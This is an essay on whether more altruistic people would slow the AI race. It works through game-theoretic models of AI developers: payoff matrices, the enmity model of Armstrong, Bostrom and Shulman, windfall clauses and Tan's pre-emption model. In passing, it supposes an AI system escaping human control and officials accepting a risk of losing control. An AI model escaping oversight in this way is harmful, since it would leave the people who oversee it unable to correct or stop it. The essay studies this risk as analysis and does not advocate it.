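# Would more cooperative or altruistic people defuse the AI race?

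## The question and the game theory it needs

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states gain from developing more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Taking care slows a developer down, because testing a system before release, studying how people might misuse it, and delaying or sometimes abandoning it when the tests go badly all use time, money and researchers that could have gone into getting there first. Firms chasing the same patent face a similar pressure, but the AI race is unusual in that many of the people running it say it is going too fast.

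In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support international work on tools for "pacing" AI, which means deliberately holding back its capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In their statement, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they explained that nobody had simply slowed down because each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so alone. In September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Some companies had already slowed down temporarily. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable,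 verifiable pacing instead of the ad hoc decisions it had made so far.

People who want a slower AI race may keep racing because they care too little about others or the future, whatever statements they sign. On this motivational explanation, better people would race less. The structural explanation is that incentives produce the race and would do so even with better-motivated people in the same jobs. The remedy is to change the people if the motivational explanation is right, and to change the incentives if the structural one is.

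### Motives and incentives

The best-known motivational claim comes from Persson and Savulescu (2017), two philosophers who were not writing about AI companies. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, they argue that human morality evolved to serve small groups competing for resources, and therefore leaves people unfit to deal with global collective action problems and with technologies that could destroy them. They conclude that moral enhancement, the deliberate improvement of people's moral dispositions, may have to include biomedical means as well as education and culture.

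There is a good economic argument for this claim in the case of AI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that many of the harms from AI fall on people who neither build nor buy it: defendants misjudged by a biased risk score, workers displaced by automation, and future generations, who cannot penalise a company today. Economists call such harms negative externalities, and expect companies to spend too little on preventing them because the harm falls on others. If neither courts nor customers penalise a company for a harm, it can affect the company's decisions only if somebody there cares about it, so more caring people would make up for the missing penalties.

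In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue for a structural view of AI risk. They object to the habit of sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents, because both labels direct attention to the last link in a causal chain. The remedy for misuse is then to change a malicious person's motives or opportunities, and the remedy for accidents is a more patient or competent engineer. In many situations, they argue, changing any one person's behaviour would leave the level of risk roughly the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

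Their main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a person in early 2018. Early commentary blamed the car's vision system, but later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that career and market pressures raised the risk. That seems right, but the case does not settle the dispute. An engineer who cared more about pedestrians might have left the brake on, and the unit might then have been closed. To find out, we would need to see such an engineer under the same pressure.

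Zwetsloot and Dafoe are talking about a change in one agent's behaviour, whereas Persson and Savulescu want to change the dispositions of a great many people. Both claims could be right, because one kinder chief executive might make no difference to a race that would never have started if all the chief executives in the industry had been kinder.

In a 2019 paper, Askell and her co-authors, then all at OpenAI, explain how the pressure builds up. In most industries, customers, liability law and regulators push companies to make safe products. These forces were weaker for AI companies, because few customers could judge how safe a complex model was and there was little regulation at the time. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company can raise its expected rank by spending less on safety. That lowers its rivals' expected ranks and gives them a reason to cut too. If all of them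 cut, they end up in about the same order as before, with more dangerous systems. Askell and her co-authors call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated but each expects to gain by not cooperating.

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. This supports the structural explanation, since people don't generally think pharmaceutical executives are unusually kind. The argument depends on an advantage to being first, and Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Their analysis is meant as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios.

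They also make a questionable simplifying assumption, that companies seek only profit. They find this implausible but describe it as a kind of worst case, because other motives, such as wanting to benefit people, will "rarely push against" responsible development. If that is true, better motives can only help, but whether it is true depends on the game the companies are playing.

### Three games

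Game theory represents a situation by its players, the choices open to each, and the payoffs, which are numbers for how good each combination of choices is for each player. Suppose two developers can each "restrain" or "race". Restraining means keeping up an acceptable level of care. Askell and colleagues stress that restrained companies can still compete on everything else. Racing means dropping that care for speed. In each cell of the table below, the developer's payoff comes first and the rival's second.

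| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival restrains, the developer gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. The developer therefore does better by racing whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Joint racing is its only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone.

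People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, applies the term to the race as a whole. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, an article on the news site Axios, applies it to the companies' position in the summer of 2026. But the same two choices make a different game when the payoffs are slightly different.

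In an assurance game, each side prefers to restrain itself if the other does and to race if the other races. This happens when exploiting a restrained rival is worse for a side than joint restraint, perhaps because a reckless race ends in disaster even for the winner. In a game of chicken, each side prefers to race if the other restrains itself and to hold back if the other races. The classic example is two drivers heading for a collision, each hoping the other will swerve.

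| Game | Race alone | Both restrain | Both race | Restrain alone | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | both race |
| Assurance game | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | one races and the other restrains |

(Assurance games and chicken each have a further equilibrium in which both sides choose at random with certain probabilities.)

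Askell and colleagues use a table of this kind to identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. Four are changes to the payoffs: joint restraint is worth more (shared upside), a player who restrains alone loses less (low exposure), a player who races against a restrained rival gains less (low advantage), and joint racing is worse (shared downside). The fifth is trust, the probability a player assigns to the other side cooperating. Given that probability, a player should restrain when the expected payoff from restraint is higher than the expected payoff from racing.

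The effect of trust depends on the game. Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. In the prisoner's dilemma above, restraint gives 3p on average and racing gives 5p + (1 − p), which is larger for every p, so trust doesn't help. In the assurance game, restraint still gives 3p but racing gives 2p + (1 − p), so a developer should restrain if p is above one half. In chicken, trust does harm, because a player who is sure that the rival will hold back does better by racing. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this in their footnotes, where they exempt "anti-coordination games", which include chicken, from their rule about trust.

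Incentives can end the dilemma without changing what developers care about. If a regulator fined every racer more than 2 units, racing would bring less than 3 against a restrained rival and less than 0 against a racing one, so even perfectly selfish developers would restrain themselves. Repetition can also help. When the same players meet repeatedly, the prospect of retaliation makes exploiting a rival less attractive, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble an assurance game. Askell and colleagues therefore consider one-shot games, if anything, too pessimistic, but they warn that the race may be closer to a one-shot game if AI progress becomes very rapid.

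### Adding concern for the other side

So far the players have cared only about their own payoffs. Real people mostly do not behave like that, even in laboratory games. Sandberg and Fabiano (2017), in *Moral Enhancement*, draw on experimental psychology to describe each person by two weights, one on their own benefit and one on the other person's. A purely individualistic person puts no weight on the other's benefit, and a fully cooperative person weights the two equally. In experiments most people fall between these two types, but some are competitive and prefer the other person to do badly.

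A single number is enough for present purposes. Let the altruism weight, a, run from 0 to 1 and say how much a player counts the other's payoff beside their own. The player then chooses as if the payoff were

own payoff + a × the other's payoff.

A player with a = 0 is selfish, and a player with a = 1 values the rival's gain as much as their own. The weight a affects what people want, but not the market, the technology or the law.

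In the earlier example, the payoffs were 5 for racing alone, 3 each for joint restraint, 1 each for joint racing and 0 for restraining alone. Against a restrained rival, restraint is now worth 3 + 3a and racing is still worth 5, because the rival gets 0. Restraint is therefore better when a exceeds 2/3. Against a racing rival, restraint is worth 5a and racing is worth 1 + a, so restraint is better when a exceeds 1/4.

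Over the wide range between the two thresholds, altruism turns the game into chicken. At a = 1/2, for example, each developer will give way to a racing rival, because half of the rival's payoff of 5 more than makes up for what the developer sacrifices. Each will still race against a restrained rival. In two of the equilibria, one developer races and the other stands aside, and the developer who looks more stubborn gets to race. If neither knows who will give way and they settle into the mixed equilibrium instead, each restrains with probability 2/3. Both then restrain with probability 4/9, exactly one races with probability 4/9, and both race with probability 1/9.

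With slightly different payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each for joint restraint, 2 each for joint racing and 0 for restraining alone, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma for selfish players. Against a restrained rival, restraint is worth 3 + 3a and racing is worth 4, so restraint is better once a exceeds 1/3. Against a racing rival, restraint is worth 4a and racing is worth 2 + 2a, so restraint equals racing only at a = 1. Between those weights, the developers are in an assurance game.

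| Payoffs | Altruism weight of both sides | Reply to a restrained rival | Reply to a racing rival | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | below 1/4 | race | race | prisoner's dilemma |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1/4 to 2/3 | race | restrain | chicken |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | above 2/3 | restrain | restrain | no dilemma |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | below 1/3 | race | race | prisoner's dilemma |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1/3 to 1 | restrain | race | assurance game |

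Moderate altruism, then, changes the kind of game before it removes the problem. Which game results depends on the main motive for racing. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a developer gains 2 by racing against a restrained rival and only 1 by racing against a racing one, so the main motive is temptation. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the gains are 1 and 2, and the main motive is fear of being left behind. In any prisoner's dilemma between two identical players, rising altruism leads first to chicken if temptation is the stronger motive, and first to an assurance game if fear is. The complaint in the pacing statement about slowing alone sounds more like fear, though nobody has measured these payoffs, and they may differ between companies and countries.

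This difference affects what altruism can do. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, two developers with a = 0.9, who care about each other almost as much as about themselves, will both race if each is certain that the other will. But altruism makes this equilibrium fragile. A developer with weight a should restrain whenever the chance that the rival restrains is above 2(1 − a)/(1 + a), which is two thirds at a = 1/2 and about 11 per cent at a = 0.9. More altruistic developers would therefore still need some assurance about each other, but much less.

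All this assumes that both sides become more altruistic. If only one does, the selfish rival still races under either set of payoffs, whatever the altruist does, so there is no joint restraint. With 5, 3, 1, 0, an altruist whose weight is above 1/4 steps aside and gets 0, while the rival gets 5 and the less caring developer wins. Sandberg and Fabiano report a related worry from other writers, that morally enhanced people would be easier to dominate. With 4, 3, 2, 0, the altruist races too at any weight below 1, because standing aside loses it 2 and gives the rival only 2 more. An observer could not tell from their behavior which developer had the better motives.

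### Concern for whom?

The weight a measures concern for the *rival*. People who wish AI developers were more altruistic usually mean concern for the public instead, and the altruism that leaders most readily show may be for their own company or country. These three kinds of concern affect a race differently.

Concern for one's own group can make the race worse. Suppose a company's leader gives the rival's interests a weight of 1/2, but also gives full weight to the interests of colleagues who gain and lose exactly as the company does. The leader's own side now counts twice, so the rival's relative weight falls to 1/4. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, this turns an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, so the leader is more inclined to race despite being less selfish. Persson and Savulescu give a reason to expect this pattern. They argue that human concern is "stratified": strongest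 for close kin, weaker for the groups with whom people cooperate, and close to nothing for strangers.

Definitions of moral improvement do not always rule this out. Under the minimal definition in *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity*, an intervention counts as moral enhancement if it makes a person more likely to consider another person's welfare and no less likely to consider anyone else's. Greater loyalty to colleagues could meet that standard, since the leader in the example counts the rival's welfare exactly as before, but it would still tip the decision towards racing.

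Most hopes for better motives rest on concern for the outsiders who bear the harm. The effect of that concern depends on how the harm comes about. Start with the selfish payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose first that each developer who races does a separate, additional harm to the public. A developer who cares about this harm loses something by racing, whatever the rival does, so the concern works like a fine. Once it is worth more than 2 units, the developer restrains even if the rival races, and the public is safer as a result.

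Suppose instead that a single racer is enough to cause the whole harm, as might be true of a system that escapes human control. If the rival holds back, a developer's concern for outsiders still counts fully, and restraint is the better choice when that concern is above 2 units. If the rival races, the damage will happen anyway, so the concern no longer affects the choice. The developer gets 1 from racing and 0 from restraint, so it races. Two developers whose concern is above 2 units are therefore in an assurance game, where joint racing remains an equilibrium however much they care about humanity. Askell and colleagues also mention the possibility that a company thinks its own winning system would be worse than no system at all, but releases it because a rival's would be worse still.

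The motivational explanation is also most plausible in the case of outsiders. The likely victims of an AI disaster are strangers, many of them not yet born. Persson and Savulescu maintain that people care less about statistical lives than about concrete individuals, and more about the near future than the distant future. If AI developers have too little of any kind of concern, it is probably concern for outsiders.

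These distinctions give a test that works for a formal model, an experiment or a historical episode. The test is to hold the incentives fixed while improving the motives, specifying whose and towards whom, and see whether the choices change. The incentives here include what each side gains by racing, what it loses by holding back alone, and what it knows about the other. If better-motivated people hold back where others would race, that supports the motivational explanation. If they race as hard or harder, that supports the structural one. The comparison is exact in a model but rougher in history, where we can only compare people of unusual conscience with colleagues under roughly the same pressure. The historical comparison is also complicated because such people sometimes use their position to change the incentives. A chief executive who lobbies for a law that binds every company has acted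 on a better motive, but the law is what makes the selfish rivals slow down.

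## A model in which hostility between rivals sets the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race that suits this test well, because one of its parameters measures how much each team minds losing to another. It first appeared as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Several later models build on the model.

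### Teams, safety and enmity

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. A team can therefore make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions.

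The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is *enmity*. If e is 0, a team does not mind who builds the AI as long as it works. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Some teams might hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success, which would put e above 1, but Armstrong and colleagues leave that case out.

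A winner with safety s therefore expects a payoff of s, and each loser expects (1 − e) times the winner's safety. Every team wants the winner to be careful, and a team cuts its own safety only because it would rather win than lose.

### Why the leader cuts corners

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake it only by taking its own safety below s − D. If it goes just far enough, it wins with an AI that works with probability of almost s − D. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. Undercutting therefore pays when

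s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader's safety is 0.6. The trailing team would have to drop its safety to 0.3 to draw level, for an expected payoff of 0.3, the same as it gets from staying behind (half of 0.6). If the leader raised its safety to 0.7, the trailing team could win with safety just under 0.4, while staying behind would bring it only 0.35. The trailing team never overtakes, but the leader gives up safety to keep it from doing so.

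To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability uniformly at random between 0 and µ. With two teams and µ = 1, the largest possible gap in capability equals the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. The gap D has probability density 2(1 − D), so small gaps are more likely than large ones. The leader's risk is 1 − D/e for gaps smaller than e and zero for larger gaps. Averaged over all gaps, the probability of disaster is e − e²/3.

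| Enmity | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.3 | Average probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.23 |

This seems to support the motivational explanation. The technology and the teams' abilities are the same in every row, and cutting enmity by three quarters cuts the risk by about two thirds.

Close races are more dangerous than average. If the lead is only 0.05 and the rival's enmity is 0.25, the leader chooses safety of 0.2, and the race ends in disaster four times out of five. If the teams are exactly level, any enmity above zero reduces safety to zero, because each team can always win by giving up a little more safety than the other. Only complete indifference about who wins would prevent this. Armstrong and colleagues find the same result when µ is close to zero, so that no team can be far ahead of another. They think µ depends mostly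 on the technology, and that people can do little to change it except steer research towards approaches in which recklessness saves little time.

It also matters which team has the better motives. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in their model the decision to undercut depends on the trailing team's enmity, not the leader's. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and does not care who wins, while the trailing team has enmity of 1. The leader still cannot raise its safety above 0.3 without losing the race. If their attitudes are swapped, the trailing team does not mind losing and has no reason to undercut, so the leader can take full precautions, however hostile the leader is. Goodwill is therefore most useful in the trailing team, and it helps only if the leader knows about it.

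The model does not let a team quit. If it did, and there were only two teams, a leader who did not mind losing would want to quit, because the other team would then have no rival and could choose full safety. But if a third team were close behind the second, the second would become the new leader and would cut corners to stay ahead of the third.

Each team in the model chooses its level of safety once and cannot change it later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper, describes earlier work on the incentive to finish first as static games of this kind, whereas its own model lets firms respond to each other over time. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the same outcome gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others. But in a slow race, the threat of retaliation might deter them from cutting safety, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

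### Information and the number of teams

So far the teams have known each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also solve two cases in which they know less.

In the first case, no team knows even its own capability. This could happen if a company knows how many researchers and chips it has but not how hard the problem is. Every team then has the same chance of winning, 1/n. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

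In the other case, each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. It chooses safety of c/(1 + e(n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble and strong teams take care. For two teams with µ = 1, the formulas give these average probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
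| 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Two teams with enmity of 0.5 run no risk while they are ignorant, but a risk of about a half once they learn something, even though their motives stay the same. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from people knowing something true.

Reducing enmity also helps less when capabilities are private. The formula gives a risk of one third even at e = 0, where no team has any reason to hurry. But at e = 0 there is also an equilibrium in which every team chooses full safety, and all of them are better off in it, so the remaining risk is probably an artefact of the solution. The middle column still suggests that moderate good will is not enough when a weak team cannot tell how weak its rival is.

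Whether private or public knowledge leads to more risk depends on µ as well as on enmity. With private knowledge, the winner takes large risks only if its capability is low, which happens only when every team's capability is low. With public knowledge, the winner takes large risks whenever the second team is close behind. When capabilities vary widely, a close second team is more common than every team having low capability. At e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 0.33 with private knowledge and 0.42 with public knowledge.

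In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It calls a race more "decisive" if a small lead gives a larger chance of winning, and it recovers the D/e result as the limit in which luck plays no part. Less decisive races are generally safer, because cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning by less. Luck also changes the result about information. In the paper's simulation with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in races so decisive that a lead of 0.1 in score gives a team at least a 65 per cent chance of winning.

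Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 showed everybody that the two sides were close, and the United States hurried its own satellite programme. The number of Soviet missiles, however, was secret. The US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when the United States learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Both cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and do not measure enmity or safety in either.

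When capabilities are public, adding teams raises the risk, because the leader's closest rival is then likely to be closer. With µ = 1 and enmity of 1, meaning that each team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the average risk rises from 0.67 for two teams to 0.83 for five. Five teams with enmity of 0.5 run a risk of 0.67, so adding three teams to the original two cancels the benefit of halving everyone's enmity. When capabilities are private, extra teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took a large risk. But at enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only once µ is nearly 4, when the risk is about 0.05 either way.

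Enmity may also affect which races are dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, a bigger lead is always at least as safe as a smaller one. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe get a different result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states that learn more about a technology over time and can wait before using it. A moderately hostile state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is nearly as capable as the leader will risk using the technology while still behind, so the shared risk falls if that state catches up.

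### What enmity measures

Enmity, e, measures only how much a team loses when a rival succeeds, compared with how much it loses in a disaster. People can have a high or low e for selfish or unselfish reasons, even though the word "enmity" suggests a moral failing and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that "Friendly teams make friendly AIs".

An executive who cares only about money and will be rich whichever company wins has an e close to zero, so if her company is behind, she will not take risks to overtake. An altruist in her place might care equally about everyone alive and think that the leading company would use its AI to seize power. If he values the future at 100 if his own company succeeds, at 20 if the rival does and at 0 after a disaster, his e is 0.8. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can take full precautions against the selfish executive but only a precaution level of 0.375 against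 the altruist. If he came to think better of the rival and valued its success at 80, his e would fall to 0.2, though he cared about people just as much. His e would also fall if he thought that a disaster would be far worse than either company's success.

Concern about a rival getting AI first is common in arguments about AI. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on a discussion with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the US government would not prevent the creation of AI, because this would only make it more likely that a foreign power created it first. Chalmers wrote that, from the government's point of view, the risks of Chinese AI would be far greater than those of American AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) contains a similar prediction, that officials could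 come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls this outlook the "competition" frame and contrasts it with a "caution" frame, which focuses on how carefully anyone builds AI. The officials need not be selfish, since people who want a good future for humanity can hold either frame.

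Tomasik's suggestions include moral tolerance and a multicultural outlook, which would weaken nationalism. He notes that there would be no reason to race if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won. He is right, but people would have to stop preferring their own side's victory, which is different from caring more about humanity.

Enmity depends on both the rival and the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the United States would presumably not have taken the same risks with the atomic bomb if it had been racing Britain instead of Germany. They add that even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut many corners over a new fighter jet, because coming second does little harm. Greater altruism could change how rivals feel about each other, but it would not change how much harm comes from losing the race.

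The altruism weight, a, shows how much such a change could do. Suppose that a rival's success is worth 1 − e to a selfish team. If both teams become altruistic, a team's own success is worth 1 + a(1 − e) to it, the rival's success is worth 1 − e + a, and a disaster is still worth 0. On a scale where its own success is again worth 1, its enmity is now

e(1 − a)/(1 + a(1 − e)).

In a race where the loser gets nothing, enmity e starts at 1, and giving weight a to the rival's payoff lowers it to 1 − a. If two teams give each other's payoffs half weight, their enmity is 0.5 and their average risk falls from 0.67 to 0.42. Moderate altruism always helps a little in this model, because teams choose how careful to be on a sliding scale and small changes in motive produce small changes in safety. In the two-by-two games, it could leave both sides racing just as before.

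That result depends on the sliding scale. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two states that must choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for whoever wins. They replace enmity with the "winner's advantage", W, which also runs from 0 to 1, and they let a catastrophe be worse than a safe win is good. In their low-uncertainty case with equally matched states, if the loser gets nothing (W = 1), each state will keep to a joint pause as long as a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad for it as a safe win would be good. It will pause while the other races only if a catastrophe would be at least 8.9 times as bad. Between these figures the states are in an assurance game. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. In this model, a change in attitudes could end a race only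 if it moved the states across a threshold.

Both e and W measure what a team loses when a rival builds AI *safely*. The model accounts for a rival's carelessness separately, through the rival's safety level, which determines the chance that it fails. Someone who thinks rivals are less safe has a further reason to deploy first, the saviour premium.

### Sharing the prize

Companies could also lower e by agreeing to make winning less valuable, for example through a windfall clause, in which AI developers promise to give a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause in 2020, mainly for fairness. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack added it to Armstrong and colleagues' model and found that it could also make the race safer.

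Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Let d be "donation enmity", which measures how much a company would lose if the money went to good causes instead of to itself. At d = 0 it values the donation as much as its own profit, and at d = 1 the donation is worth nothing to it. The clause has the same effect on the companies' choices as lowering enmity from e to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

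In the earlier example, the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. With d set to 0.4, if both companies pledge 53 per cent of the prize, their enmity falls to 0.3, which is low enough for the leader to take full precautions. Despite the pledge, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.79, because it no longer runs a 40 per cent risk of disaster. The trailing company's expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.55, so both would sign out of self-interest.

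Companies can also gain by signing before they know who is ahead. In Bova and colleagues' main example, with two companies, µ = 2 and enmity of 0.5, the average risk without a clause is 0.23. As long as d is no more than about 0.4, each company does better by pledging the whole prize, which removes the risk completely. They find that companies gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous. But a leader already far enough ahead to be fully safe gains nothing. Because the clause needs every competitor to join, Bova and colleagues would have it take effect only once all of them have signed. They acknowledge that a company rich enough to trigger the clause might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts that enforce it.

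Motives still matter under the clause. If d is 1, the formula returns the original e whatever the pledge, because for a company that gets nothing from the donations, the clause reduces the value of winning and the value of avoiding a disaster in the same proportion. A wholly selfish company would need some other reason to value the donations, perhaps that they improve the economy it sells to. But the clause strengthens the effect of a modest concern for the public. A company that values a dollar for good causes at 60 cents can end up racing as if it did not care who won.

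Rivals with no concern for the public could instead share the prize with each other. Suppose the loser of a race between selfish companies would normally get nothing, but the winner must give it a share t of the prize. The winner keeps 1 − t, and enmity falls from 1 to 1 − t/(1 − t). Giving the loser a third of the prize lowers enmity to 0.5, the same as if each company gave the other's payoff half as much weight as its own. An equal split lowers it to zero, as perfect altruism would.

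In this model, a contract to share the prize and altruism have the same effect, so the choice between them depends on which one people can bring about. A contract needs a court or some other power to enforce it against the winner, while altruism needs no enforcement but is hard to prove to a rival. Close races require a lot of either. With a lead of 0.05 in a winner-takes-all race, full safety requires an altruism weight of 0.95 or a payment to the loser of about 49 per cent of the prize. Hardly anyone values a competitor's gains at 95 per cent of their own, but business partners often split their profits equally. Armstrong and colleagues' suggestions for lowering enmity include building trust, sharing technology and merging rival teams into joint projects. A merger also removes a competitor, and it doesn't require the people involved to like each other any better.

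## A model in which concern about catastrophe speeds up the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fear of disaster makes a race safer because it lowers enmity. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, nearly reaches the opposite conclusion. He models two states competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do all the cognitive work people can), though the reasoning also fits companies. In the May 2026 draft, he argues that how bad a catastrophe would be has no effect on when the states deploy, as long as the catastrophe would hurt both equally, whichever one caused it. If a state also believes that its own AGI is the safer one, fearing catastrophe more makes it deploy sooner.

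### Why the cost of catastrophe cancels

The state that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Let V be the value of a safe AGI and π the chance that the AGI is safe, which rises with time spent on safety research. An unsafe AGI causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. Only the leader pays the deployment cost, I. If the AGI is safe, the follower gets a share S of its value. The expected payoffs are

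leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both payoffs include the expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, because the follower suffers from the leader's mistake as much as the leader does. When a state compares leading with following by subtracting one payoff from the other, this loss cancels, leaving (1 − 2S)πV − I. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose that deployment costs 10 (I), the chance of a safe AGI is 0.6 (π), a catastrophe would cause each state a loss of 300 (D), and the follower gets no share (S = 0). The *pre-emption threshold*, the value of V at which leading becomes as good as following, is I/((1 − 2S)π), or 16.7. The *survival threshold*, the value at which the leader expects to break even, is (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), or 216.7. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". At V = 100, the leader expects to lose 70 and the follower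 expects to lose 120, so each state would rather lead than follow, although both would get 0 if neither deployed.

The states cannot simply decide to wait until V reaches 216.7, because if one plans to deploy then, the other does better by deploying slightly earlier. The one that planned to wait then has a reason to go earlier still, and so on down to 16.7, where being first is no longer worth the deployment cost.

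If the loss from a catastrophe is 600 instead of 300, the survival threshold rises to 416.7 but the pre-emption threshold stays at 16.7. The suicide region gets wider, and the states deploy exactly when they did before. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that does not strike first in a standoff can expect to survive, but waiting in the AGI race gives no such protection. A more destructive nuclear war therefore makes only the choice to strike worse, which discourages it.

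### Adding altruism

The states in Tan's model care only about their own payoffs, but we can give both of them an altruism weight, a. If L is the leader's payoff and F the follower's, leading is then worth L + aF and following is worth F + aL. The difference, (1 − a)(L − F), has the same sign as L − F for any a below 1, so the pre-emption threshold remains 16.7. Even if each state valued the other's payoff at 99 per cent of its own, they would still deploy in the suicide region.

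Altruistic states deploy at the same moment as selfish ones in this model. Once one of them is going to deploy, all that remains to be settled is which state gets the better of two positions. Swapping the positions leaves the total payoff unchanged, so a state that values its own payoff even slightly more than its rival's wants the better one. Altruism does raise the survival threshold, to 316.7 at a = 1/2 and 416.7 at a = 1, because an altruist also counts the rival's losses. Altruistic states therefore regard deploying as a worse mistake than selfish states do. The threshold at a = 1 is also Tan's threshold for a benevolent planner who adds the two payoffs together.

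Concern for the public does no better, because a government that counts harm to outsiders just has a larger D, which cancels. Some people would mind causing a catastrophe themselves more than they would mind somebody else causing the same one. That would help, because the extra aversion applies only to leading and so does not cancel. If both states put it at 300, their pre-emption threshold rises to 216.7 and the suicide region disappears. Even one such state could be enough if the other knew about its aversion, because the other would no longer have to hurry to avoid being second.

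### The saviour premium

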